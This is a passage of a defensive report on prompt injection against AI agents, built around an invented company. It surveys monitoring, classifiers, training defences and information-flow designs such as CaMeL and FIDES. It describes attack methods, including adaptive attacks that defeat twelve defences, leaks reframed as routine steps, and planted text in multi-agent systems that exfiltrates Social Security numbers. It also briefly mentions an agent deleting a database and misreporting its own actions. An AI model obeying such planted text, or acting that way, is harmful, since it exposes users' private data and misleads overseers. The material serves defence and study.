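A visited link is weaker evidence of theft than a used key, because security scanners open links to check for malware. Large American providers also came back to some of Dragos's links. Such a visit still means a system stored or processed part of a prompt in a way the customer may not have expected, but it doesn't mean that somebody stole it. There is no such innocent explanation when somebody tries an AWS key and then searches for more credentials.

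The study can't show how common theft is. Dragos didn't name the breached providers. A thief who read the prompts without touching the bait would have gone unnoticed, so the count of three is a minimum.

OpenRouter is a service that forwards customers' requests to many providers. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that, in response to the findings, it had dropped three providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider. Some of those withdrawals were precautions. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. The company told the customers who might be affected and began adapting the bait test to run continually. Before November, customers who chose a zero-retention endpoint had mostly relied on the provider's assurance that it kept no data.

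Larkfield can copy this method at little expense. It could add an invented customer with a unique email address to its database, and put a fake key in a file that no one has reason to open. A message to that address would show that the record had leaked, without Larkfield collecting any employee's or customer's text. The method would not detect leaks that included neither the invented customer nor the fake key.

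### Recording every tool call

The most direct way to answer the five questions is for the harness to keep a trace, a record of one run. Each trace has its own identifier and includes every model call and tool call, with the times, inputs and results. A trace of Larkfield's leak would begin with the stranger's email and show the search, the customer record that came back, and the full web address with the discount in it.

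The harness has to produce the record, because the model's account of its own actions can be wrong, as Lemkin found. The harness should also pass the run's identifier to each outside service. If the customer database stores that identifier with each search, Larkfield can distinguish the agent's searches from the invoicing script's, even though both use the same key.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose formats many companies already use to record what their software does, publishes conventions for tracing AI systems. They set standard names for details such as the agent, model, tool and number of tokens, so that one monitoring product can read traces from different vendors' agents. Recording the text of prompts and answers, or a tool's inputs and results, is optional, and the conventions recommend leaving all of it out by default. A company that accepts the defaults would see that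 the agent fetched a web page just after it searched the database, but not the discount or the planted instruction.

Logging the text reveals far more but creates a lot of data, because the harness sends the growing prompt again at every step. If a run has 100 tool calls and each adds 2,000 tokens, the last prompt contains 200,000 tokens, but saving every prompt in full would store about 10 million. Saving only what is new at each step reduces that to 200,000, but the harness then also has to save the new text whenever it replaces the history with a shorter version.

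Larkfield can probably afford to store the traces, but their contents are a bigger problem. The traces would put customers' emails, credit notes and any passwords the agent came across in a single store, outside the permissions that protected the originals. The trainee who isn't allowed to open Hadley Water's credit notes could find them in a trace. Filtering the text first would remove card numbers and recognisable keys, but like any other DLP, the filter could miss reworded secrets.

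A sensible compromise is to keep the bare trace for a long time and the text for a short time, with the text in a separate encrypted store that only a few investigators can open. OpenTelemetry's conventions let the trace hold a reference to text stored elsewhere. It is hard to choose how long to keep the text. If Larkfield deletes it after thirty days and Hadley Water complains after ninety, the investigators will know which page the agent requested but not which text made it do so.

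Even the full text only narrows the search for the cause to what was in the context. An engineer would still have to repeat the run with and without the suspicious passage to test whether it was the cause.

### Records from the provider

A company can't put its own tracing inside ChatGPT or Copilot, so it depends on what the vendor records. OpenAI and Anthropic offer large business customers a compliance interface that lets the customer's software collect employees' conversations and uploaded files. Microsoft keeps Copilot prompts and answers outside the audit log, in a separate store that authorised investigators can search.

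These interfaces recover much of what employees typed and what the assistant replied. They would have helped with ShadowLeak only if they also included the agent's own web requests, which a buyer should ask about. They are designed mainly for the vendors' chat products, so Larkfield, which built its own agent, would still have to record the prompts itself.

The loss of privacy falls mostly on employees. People ask assistants about their health, their pay and their managers, and a compliance interface lets their employer read those conversations. Copying the conversations into the company's own archive also gives thieves a second place to steal them from.

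Microsoft's standard auditing service includes records of its own AI products, but Microsoft charges per record for other companies' AI applications and keeps those records for 180 days. If a customer discovers a leak through one of those applications more than 180 days after it happened, the records will be gone unless the customer saved a copy.

Zero data retention can make an incident harder to investigate. If the provider keeps no prompts, there is less for a thief to steal later, but the provider also has less to give an investigator. A company that chooses zero retention for safety needs to keep its own logs.

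Customers can test a vendor's logging even though they can't inspect its code. Larkfield could have Copilot read ten known files each week, wording the requests differently, and check that ten entries appear in the log. Korman found the missing entries in roughly this way, in a product that companies around the world were using for compliance.

### Outbound gateways

An outbound gateway is a server that every request from an agent must pass through to reach the internet. It can decrypt each request, record the complete address and contents, and block destinations that aren't on an approved list. Larkfield's gateway would have shown what the agent sent, the one fact that Larkfield's network monitor couldn't recover.

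The best evidence for a list of allowed sites comes from Lan and colleagues. Their agent tried to contact the attacker's server in all thirty runs of that test, and the list blocked it every time, so this result makes sense, unlike the DLP results. However, the attacker's site was not on the list. Lan and colleagues warn that an attacker can send data through a trusted site that forwards requests elsewhere, as EchoLeak did with Teams.

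A gateway that decrypts traffic also handles every password and customer record that passes through it. If it saves complete requests, it becomes another store of sensitive text that Larkfield has to protect. It would not capture requests from an agent such as Deep Research, because those start on the vendor's servers.

The list is also awkward for an agent that reads strangers' specification sheets, since Larkfield can't approve their websites in advance. The gateway could instead allow only the exact links that appeared in the enquiry and refuse any address the agent had changed. That would have blocked the request containing the discount and left a record of the attempt. An attacker could still put several links in the email and have the agent spell out the discount by choosing which ones to open, much as Rehberger did with ChatGPT's images. Limiting the number of links the agent may open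 for each enquiry would mean that very little information could leak this way.

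## October 2025 onward: Training and filters tested against attackers who adapt

Larkfield's trace and gateway only matter once the agent has followed a planted instruction. AI companies have tried to make agents ignore such instructions by training models to rank instructions by source and adding filters that look for injected text. By October 2025, the developers of many such defences had reported that almost no attacks got through. Researchers then tested twelve of these defences with attacks adapted to them.

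### Training a model to rank its instructions

Instruction-hierarchy training teaches a model to give system messages the most weight and retrieved text the least. A developer collects prompts in which two sources conflict, such as a user's request to summarise a web page and an instruction on the page to do something else. Training on these prompts makes the model more likely to write the summary and ignore the instruction on the page.

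*IPI-proxy* (Chen, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) describes two research methods for training models to resist prompt injection. StruQ trains a model on prompts that keep instructions and data in separate sections. SecAlign uses preference optimisation, which rewards the model for answers that resist an injection.

The rule is hard to teach because a model that ignored every request in an email would be safe but useless. The model has to learn which requests fit the job its owner gave it. When Dana Ortiz emails Larkfield to ask for a price, the agent should do what she asks, although she is an outsider. If she asks for another customer's price, it should refuse. Even good training can only make it very rare, not impossible, for a model to obey instructions on a web page.

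### Filters that look for injected text

An injection classifier is a separate model that reads incoming text, or the agent's output, and estimates how likely it is to contain an injection. If the estimate passes a threshold, the harness withholds the text. Classifiers are appealing largely because a company can add one without changing its main model. The EchoLeak email evaded one such classifier, Microsoft's XPIA.

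If Larkfield receives 500 genuine emails a day and its classifier wrongly flags 1% of them, five customers a day get no reply unless somebody checks the blocked messages. Raising the classifier's threshold would let most of those emails through, but it would also let through more attacks.

### Why a 1% success rate can still mean a likely break-in

Researchers usually measure both kinds of defence by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Some vendors instead report the share of attempts that the model resists.

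A low success rate can be misleading because attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, an attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and about a 95% chance in 300. Emails cost almost nothing to send, and a failed injection may leave no sign that anyone tried.

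Real attempts are not independent, however. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported tests of Claude Opus 4.5 by Gray Swan, a firm that sells security testing for AI. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If attempts were independent, the rates would be 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. The likely reason for the difference is that some attacks almost never work on a given task, however often they are repeated. In the extreme case, if an attack always worked on 5% of agents and never on the rest, a hundred identical attempts on the same agent would succeed no more often than one.

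The formula can also understate the risk, because it holds p constant. An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance the next time.

### Twelve defences against an attacker who learns

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested defences against attackers who adapt to them. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, companies with little commercial reason to make such defences look weak. They objected that developers usually tested a defence with a fixed list of old attacks, or with automated attacks not tailored to it. If developers train a model to resist known attacks and then test it on similar ones, they learn little about how it will handle new attacks.

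An adaptive attacker writes candidate texts, tries them on the defended system, scores the results, uses the best ones to write the next batch, and repeats. Nasr and colleagues did this in four ways. The first used the model's internals to calculate which changes to the text would help. The second used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write better attacks. In the third, a language model repeatedly rewrote the most successful candidates. The fourth was an online competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to break it.

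Most of the twelve defences had originally reported success rates near zero. The team got similar results when it ran the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a set of realistic agent tasks with planted injections. Spotlighting, which uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, let through as few as 1% of these attacks. So did Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. MetaSecAlign, a later version of SecAlign, had reported 2%. The adaptive attacks did far better:

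| Type of defence | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | Spotlighting | Over 95% |
| Prompt wording | Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| Prompt wording | RPO | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Every case tested |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Classifier | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Over 90% each |
| Classifier | PIGuard | 71% |
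| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| Hidden check | MELON | 95% |

RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly address jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get harmful answers. The other ten defend against prompt injection.

The classifiers failed for much the same reason as Microsoft's did against EchoLeak. Many of the successful attack texts contained nothing obviously hostile. One was written as a company policy on rescheduling meetings that required the agent to delete a file. A classifier strict enough to catch that would also block many genuine policies.

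MELON, one of the twelve defenses, checks whether an agent's action was caused by the user's request or by text its tools returned. It runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless one to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call again, the retrieved text probably caused it. The researchers' search attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of this check. When they gave the attacker full knowledge of it, the attacker soon found texts that told the model to behave well if it was only writing a summary, and success rose to 95%.

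On a selected set of tasks and defences, the automated search method's attacks succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human competitors together succeeded in all of them.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much it would cost. The 96% success rate against MetaSecAlign is therefore not an estimate of how often real attacks would work. When attacking the classifiers, the attacker also saw the confidence score after each attempt. A stranger who emails Larkfield never sees that score and may not learn whether the agent obeyed. But an attacker could buy the same filter, rent the same model and practise in private before sending Larkfield a single email. Nasr and colleagues still recommend classifiers as one layer of protection because these filters stop careless attackers.

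### The same leak in different words

The adaptive attacks needed many automated attempts or hundreds of people. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, had considerable success by rewording an attack by hand. Their test agent held a fake secret and was told to send it only to one trusted site. It read a web page, then chose a single action, which its tools recorded but did not carry out.

The researchers first used ten types of attack with fairly plain wording. They then wrote eight versions of one of these, most of which presented the leak as a routine step, such as filling in a required field or adding a checksum. Others made the attacker's site look like the trusted one.

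| Model | Plain attacks | Reworded attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 26% | 27.5% |

GPT-4o appeared immune to the plain attacks, but two of the reworded versions worked on it every time. A test with one set of wordings can therefore badly overstate safety. The results don't show how today's leading models would do, because all six models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and four are small enough to run on a good laptop.

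Rahman and Kim also tested GPT-4o without its order to keep the secret confidential. The plain attacks still failed every time, and the reworded ones succeeded 38.1% of the time, compared with 31.9% with the order. Two runs of an identical set-up had given 32% and 40%, so that difference is too small to mean much, and the order had almost no effect. GPT-4o seems to have ignored the plain attacks because they didn't look like part of its task, and followed the reworded ones because they did. This fits the finding of Ye and colleagues that models identify who is speaking largely by how the text sounds.

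A longer order worked better, but it depended too much on exact wording for a company to rely on it safely. When the researchers listed the forbidden actions and banned sending the secret "in any form", all 120 reworded attacks failed. When they kept the list but dropped those three words, 48.8% succeeded.

The training defence did no better. SecAlign stopped a standard injection in all twenty attempts, while the undefended version of the same model followed it every time. Against the reworded attacks, the SecAlign model leaked in 32.5% of attempts and the undefended one in 21.2%. Results varied too much between runs to conclude that SecAlign made things worse. The model had learned to resist the attacks it was trained on, but this resistance didn't carry over to an agent with tools and a secret.

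A separate classifier did much better than the agent. Rahman and Kim asked GPT-4o mini only whether a page contained an instruction to disclose, sign, encode or send a secret. It flagged all 80 of the reworded pages and none of the clean ones. They call this an upper bound because their question described the attack they were using. They also didn't try to disguise the pages from the classifier, as an adaptive attacker would.

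They also measured how much work the attacker needed. They wrote five paraphrases of the checksum attack, whose success rates on GPT-4o ranged from 0% to 100%, with an average of 52%. An attacker who tried two of them at random would succeed 82% of the time, and one who tried three would succeed 96% of the time. If the attempts were independent, these rates would be only 77% and 89%. The attacker does better because each try uses a new wording and never repeats one that has already failed.

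Inventing a new kind of attack was much harder. The researchers tried thirteen new ideas ten times each, and all of them failed. They had expected some to work and reported finding no rule for predicting which would. This is mildly encouraging, but it also makes a working text more useful to attackers once it leaks, because other people can adapt it with little skill.

Rahman and Kim also tested four of their pages on ChatGPT itself, with a fake secret in the conversation. None of the 48 attempts worked, although GPT-4o had leaked every time on two of the same pages through OpenAI's API. ChatGPT may have used a newer model, a filter or stricter instructions, and an outsider can't tell which. The test counted only secrets that appeared in the reply, so it didn't cover leaks through a connector.

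### Results for newer models

Newer models are much more resistant to prompt injection than the ones in that study. OpenAI now trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker rewarded for finding weaknesses. This is closer to what Nasr and colleagues recommended than StruQ or SecAlign were. They pointed out that training had produced real robustness in image recognition only when developers kept generating new attacks during training, and then only against the kinds of attack they had generated.

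OpenAI reports direct and indirect injection separately. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks but 3.77% of indirect ones. A month later, in September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks. Its failure rate was therefore 0.21%, about one-eighteenth of GPT-5.6 Sol's. GPT-6 Sol, from the same generation as Astra, improved much less. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reported that it still failed on 2.87% of indirect attacks, about fourteen times Astra's rate.

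Anthropic's results also vary widely by setting. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted programming environment. It did badly when operating a computer through its graphical interface. Anthropic's extra safeguards helped, but more than half of the attacks still succeeded within 200 attempts. The figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 in the table come from The Decoder.

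| Model | Test | Attempts | Attacker's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no extra safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no extra safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's injection benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's injection benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
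| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks | Average per attempt | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks | Average per attempt | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's indirect attacks | Average per attempt | 0.21% |

None of these figures covers Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the models a company would probably choose between in December 2026.

The table can be used to compare models on the same test, such as Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but not to rank Anthropic's models against OpenAI's, because the two tests used different attacks on different tasks. The formula would turn GPT-6 Astra's 0.21% into about 3% over fifteen attempts, which looks slightly worse than Opus 5's 2.0%, but the formula has already proved unreliable. Some of the improvement in OpenAI's figures may also come from familiarity with one attacker, because GPT-Red helped to train Astra and supplied the attacks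 in the test.

Outside testers who attack every model in the same way can provide a fairer comparison. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this in a large public competition on indirect injection, run by Gray Swan with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies. Gray Swan says its research also measured whether successful attacks went undetected, which matters to a company that relies on its employees to notice attacks. The firm plans to repeat the competition every quarter with new scenarios, which should keep it useful for longer than a fixed set of tests. OpenAI has already retired two of its own injection tests because recent models do too well on them.

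Chu surveyed research up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions, such as planting false facts in an agent's memory. One attack in the survey, MINJA, got its text into an agent's memory 98.2% of the time using only ordinary queries. A model could do very well in every row of the table above and still be vulnerable to these attacks.

Larkfield can also test its own agent with a tool that Chen and colleagues built for agents that may visit only approved websites. Most benchmarks can't test these agents because they put their attacks on sites the agents can't reach. The tool intercepts a real page from an approved site and adds one of 820 known attack texts before the agent reads it. The test would reveal a badly configured agent, but passing it would be much weaker evidence that an agent is safe, because the 820 texts are the sort of fixed list that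 Nasr and colleagues warned about.

### Whether the problem will ever go away

In December 2025, David C of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that prompt injection would probably never be eliminated. OpenAI, which sells agents, admitted the same month that the problem may never be fully solved, according to a later article in The Decoder.

Later statements have been more optimistic about the models but haven't contradicted either warning. In September 2026 OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most robust model against prompt injection and said it had "saturated" the test for direct attacks, though a new attacker might do better than the attacks in that test. The NCSC contributed to the Australian Signals Directorate's cautious 2026 guidance. The software security project OWASP also published a new list of the main risks in 2026. Rahman and Kim quote its advice to design systems so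 that nothing important breaks "when the model is fooled—and it will be".

The most encouraging result is Opus 5's as a browser agent, where the attacker failed in all 129 test scenarios. The Decoder's headline suggested that Anthropic may have solved prompt injection for browsers. However, the attacker's true success rate could still be about 2%, and the test used Anthropic's own software, which may add protections that a harness like Larkfield's lacks. Even so, the result is much better than those of early 2026.

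David C's argument and these results can both be right. He was writing about how models work, and a model could have the fault he described even if it failed only once in a million attempts. But the failure rate is what matters to a company.

Suppose attackers send Larkfield twenty well-made prompt injections a year. If each attempt is independent and succeeds at the rate in OpenAI's tests, the chance that the company's agent obeys at least one is 54% with GPT-5.6 Sol, 44% with GPT-6 Sol and 4% with GPT-6 Astra. These numbers are rough, and TechRepublic rightly warns that rates from OpenAI's tests are not the probability of a real breach. But the drop from 54% to 4% is large enough to be worth paying for, and a company that picks its model on price alone could miss most of it.

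The improvement looks smaller to an attacker who doesn't need any particular company's agent to obey. At a success rate of 0.21%, an email sent to 10,000 companies would work on about 21 of their agents.

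## 2025 and 2026: Systems that limit what a deceived agent can do

In 2025 and 2026, several companies and research groups designed agents assuming that the model will sometimes obey planted instructions. They put most of the restrictions in ordinary software around the model, so the wording of an email cannot change them.

### The Rule of Two

The simplest design is a rule about what to connect to an agent. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, an agent may have at most two of these properties in one session:

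- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. A new session has to start with a fresh context, because text left over from an earlier task could still influence the agent.

Meta based the rule partly on Willison's lethal trifecta, but its last property is broader because it includes changing data as well as sending it. Larkfield's sales agent has all three of Meta's properties even though Priya sends its replies, because its database key lets it change records. A read-only key would bring the agent within the rule if Priya actually checks the drafts.

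Meta admits that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database apparently hadn't read any attacker's text, so it could have satisfied the rule and still deleted everything.

Least privilege closes part of that gap. For Larkfield's agent, it would mean access to one inbox, permission to read customer records and add notes, and no permission to delete anything. But fixed permissions stay the same whatever the agent uses them for. The agent needs to see Hadley Water's discount to answer Hadley Water, and the same access lets it disclose the discount to a rival. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes a similar point, that a valid credential doesn't show which actions somebody has authorised. Some newer systems therefore make an agent's permissions depend on what it has read so far.

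### Planning before reading

Chen and colleagues credit Beurer-Kellner and co-authors with organising the main design patterns for agents that handle untrusted text. In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model chooses its tool calls before it reads anything from outside, so outside text can't add a call. In the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, a quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text, and a separate model that never sees that text plans the work.

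For a price enquiry, Larkfield's planning model might write four steps: fetch the email, have the quarantined model extract a part number and a quantity, look up the price, and draft a reply. If the email contains an instruction to send the customer list, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it can only fill in the part number and quantity fields.

The attacker can still put false values in those fields. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a plan that finds Bob's email address in a channel's messages and then sends him a note. If the attacker planted text in the channel that gave their own address as Bob's, the agent would follow its plan exactly and send the note to the attacker.

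CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, adds labels to deal with this. Nikolaou and colleagues describe how it works:

1. The planning model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the quarantined model extracts it and the interpreter stores it as a variable.
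4. Each value has a label that records where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy for that tool, which checks the labels and allows or denies the call.

A policy could require the recipient's address to come from a trusted source, such as the company directory. The interpreter would then block a note to an address the quarantined model had found in the channel.

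### How FIDES handles text it has to read

An agent can't fully plan some tasks in advance, because the next step may depend on what an email says. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft describe FIDES, which can handle such tasks. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the tools return, whereas a FIDES agent can read a result and change its plan, but loses permissions if it does.

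When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES puts the text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool or ask a quarantined model about it without seeing the contents. If the model opens the variable, FIDES treats the model's whole context as untrusted, and its policies block some tool calls for the rest of the run.

Costa and colleagues also describe a compromise that limits what the quarantined model can pass to the planning model. Suppose the user wants a calendar entry if any of three emails asks for a meeting. The quarantined model may answer only yes or no, and the planning model sees that answer. A policy can accept this because a single yes or no is too short to contain an instruction.

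Labels combine according to two rules. Anything derived from untrusted data is untrusted. Anything derived from several sources may go only to people who can read all of them. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may receive a summary of both.

The policies then depend only on the labels. In Kolluri and colleagues' version, an agent may take a consequential action, such as changing a record, only if it decided to do so in a trusted context. It may send data if its context is trusted or if every recipient is allowed to read the data. A trusted context is enough because a user who asks the agent to send somebody a file presumably wants that person to have it.

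### The customer list and the discount

Suppose Larkfield builds its sales agent on FIDES and lets it send replies without Priya. A stranger emails, claims to be an auditor and asks for the customer list. The agent opens the email to read the request, so its context becomes untrusted. The model treats the claim as true, retrieves the list and writes a reply.

| Value | Source | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
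| Larkfield's instruction to answer enquiries | Trusted | Anyone |
| The stranger's email | Untrusted | Sales staff and the stranger |
| Public price list | Trusted | Anyone |
| Customer list | Trusted | Sales staff |
| Reply containing the customer list | Untrusted | Sales staff |

The reply combines information that sales staff and the stranger may read with information that only sales staff may read, so only sales staff may read the reply. When the agent tries to send it, the policy blocks the call because the context is untrusted and the recipient isn't a permitted reader. The policy would have allowed a reply containing only public prices.

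Rewording the customer list wouldn't get it past the rule, because the label depends on what data went into the reply, not on its wording. DLP software lacks this protection. The rule can also stop leaks through web addresses. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* suggests treating links to unapproved sites as public channels, so a policy would refuse a link that contained private data.

Now Dana Ortiz asks the price of forty pumps. The agent opens her email, retrieves Hadley Water's record and drafts a quotation with the 12% discount. Larkfield has labelled the record for sales staff only, as it did the customer list. The reply's permitted readers are therefore {sales staff, Ortiz} ∩ {sales staff} = {sales staff}, so the policy blocks the agent from sending Ortiz the quotation, even though the discount is her own.

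Larkfield can fix this by labelling the discount as readable by sales staff and Hadley Water. The agent can then send it to Ortiz but still not to a rival. But somebody has to label the individual fields, and the agent must leave the credit notes in the same record hidden, because opening them would remove Ortiz from the list of readers. Relabelling also doesn't help if Ortiz asks for a new delivery address, because the agent would be changing a record after opening an outside email, which the policy forbids no matter who may read the record. Unless Larkfield relaxes the policy, Priya has to approve the change.

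The same labels can prevent leaks that involve no attacker. In Microsoft's example, one colleague has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and another, who isn't supposed to know about it yet, has emailed to ask about it. An agent clearing Alex's inbox might answer the question. Because Alex is the only person who may read both emails, the policy stops the agent from sending the answer on its own.

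### How much work the agents still finished

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. An ordinary agent without policy checks carried out 152 of the planted attacks, while FIDES with the checks on carried out none. The test used one fixed type of attack. That would be a serious weakness in a test of a filter, but it matters less here because the policies don't depend on the attack's wording.

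The labels, however, were better than a company could expect its own to be. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so no attack could come from a field they had overlooked. Larkfield would have to work out which fields an outsider can write to. In the ForcedLeak attack, the planted text was stored among the company's own Salesforce records, so labeling text by where it was stored would have marked it as trusted.

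The cost in finished work was large. These are the shares of tasks the agents completed when nobody was attacking them:

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Some of this loss came from GPT-4o getting confused by hidden variables. With o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. A better model won't remove the rest, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy can't distinguish from a prompt injection.

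*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives CaMeL's completion rate on the AgentDojo benchmark as 67%, but the reference it cites for this figure leads to a different paper. Kolluri and colleagues report that this kind of defence causes a loss of up to 30% on the same benchmark.

They also argue that the usual comparison with an unprotected agent is unfair, because few companies would let such an agent send money or delete files without asking. They instead compared FIDES with an agent that asks before every consequential action. With o3-mini, another OpenAI reasoning model, that agent completed 24.3% of AgentDojo's tasks without any human approval, and FIDES completed 50.1%. Prudentia, the researchers' improved version of FIDES, completed 59.1%. It tells the model what the policies are, so the model can avoid planning actions they would block.

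Prudentia can also ask a person to vouch for a piece of text. If an email lists ten jobs, one approval of the email replaces ten approvals of separate actions. This should make people less likely to click "yes" out of habit, but a mistaken approval can do more harm, because it also marks any instruction planted in the email as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would catch every attack, which is optimistic.

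### Keeping the main agent's memory clean

*AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) aims to leave the agent more freedom. Its starting point is that an ordinary agent keeps everything its tools return, so planted text has another chance to work at every step. In the paper's tests of an undefended agent on tasks with four rounds of tool use, injections succeeded 60.5% of the time when they arrived in the first round, 15.4% in the second and 5.9% in the third.

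In AgentSys, the main agent starts a separate worker for each tool call. The worker reads the raw result in its own context and returns only certain fields in a fixed format, which ordinary code checks. The main agent never sees the worker's context, including any planted text in it. It uses the returned fields to decide what to do next, so it doesn't need a complete plan at the start.

This isolation alone cut the attack success rate to 2.19%. With further checks on the workers' tool calls and results, the rate fell to 0.78% on AgentDojo and 4.25% on ASB, another benchmark. The agent completed 64.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 63.5% without AgentSys, perhaps because a shorter context was easier to work with.

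That sacrifices much less usefulness than FIDES does, but it doesn't provide the same kind of guarantee. The format check can confirm that a delivery address looks like an address, but not that it is the customer's.

### Enforcement in the operating system

All these designs require a company to rebuild its agent. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes Argus, a defense that attaches to an existing agent. Argus works in the kernel, the part of the operating system that programs must go through to open a file or use the network.

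Argus bases the agent's permissions on what the user typed. A language model lists the files and sites that the request names, along with what the user wants done with each. Ordinary code then discards anything that doesn't match the user's words. If the user asks only for a summary of a report, the agent gets permission to read the report but not to delete it.

The kernel holds risky operations, such as sending data or deleting an older file, until Argus authorises them. If the permissions don't determine whether to allow an operation, a second language model checks whether it fits the task. Argus also tracks which processes have touched passwords and keys. In the researchers' example, the user asks the agent to repair a failing test, and planted text contains an instruction to upload a cloud-service key. Argus holds the connection and kills the process that tried to make it. The agent then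 goes back to the repair.

Kashyap and colleagues tested Argus with 126 attacks on agents that ran real commands:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without Argus | Attacks that succeeded with Argus | Tasks completed with Argus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 98.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 96.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 97.6% |

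The 38.9% for GPT-5.1 includes fifteen attempts to shut down Argus itself, all of which failed. Judging by the paper's results for each type of attack, the other totals leave these attempts out. Leaving them out for GPT-5.1 too would raise its rate to 44.1%.

Argus did best against attacks that ran unusual commands. With every model except Opus 4.7, it stopped only 20% to 47% of the attacks that arrived through files, search results and web pages, because these used the same operations as legitimate work. It also raised false alarms in 28% of GLM-5.2's harmless runs, though this rarely kept the agent from finishing.

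The same researchers ran CaMeL with GPT-5.1. It stopped 54.8% of the attacks, compared with 61.1% for Argus, and completed only 77% of the tasks. Their comparison doesn't explain why CaMeL let so many attacks through. Fifteen of the attacks were in the user's own request, which CaMeL trusts by design, but these account for at most about a quarter of the failures. The command line may also be a bad fit for CaMeL, whose guarantees cover only what its policy forbids, because it is hard to write a policy for a single tool that can do almost anything.

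A more basic limitation for a company like Larkfield is that Argus protects the computer the agent runs on, while Larkfield's customer records are on someone else's computer. Argus controls which servers the agent can contact, but not which requests it makes to them, so the permission that lets an agent search the customer database could also let it delete records.

### When agents pass data to one another

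Companies sometimes divide work among several agents so that none can do much damage alone. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) tested whether that is enough. They built a coordinating agent that passed requests to a database agent and a notification agent. The database agent could not send email, and the notification agent could not read the database. The database agent could open a private table of employees' US Social Security numbers only for users with the right privileges.

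The attacker had no such privileges but could plant text in a public table. A privileged user then asked a harmless question, such as which department an employee worked in. The database agent read the planted text, collected the private numbers using that user's access, and told the coordinator to have them emailed to an outside address. The coordinator passed the instruction to the notification agent, which sent the email, and no agent exceeded its own permissions.

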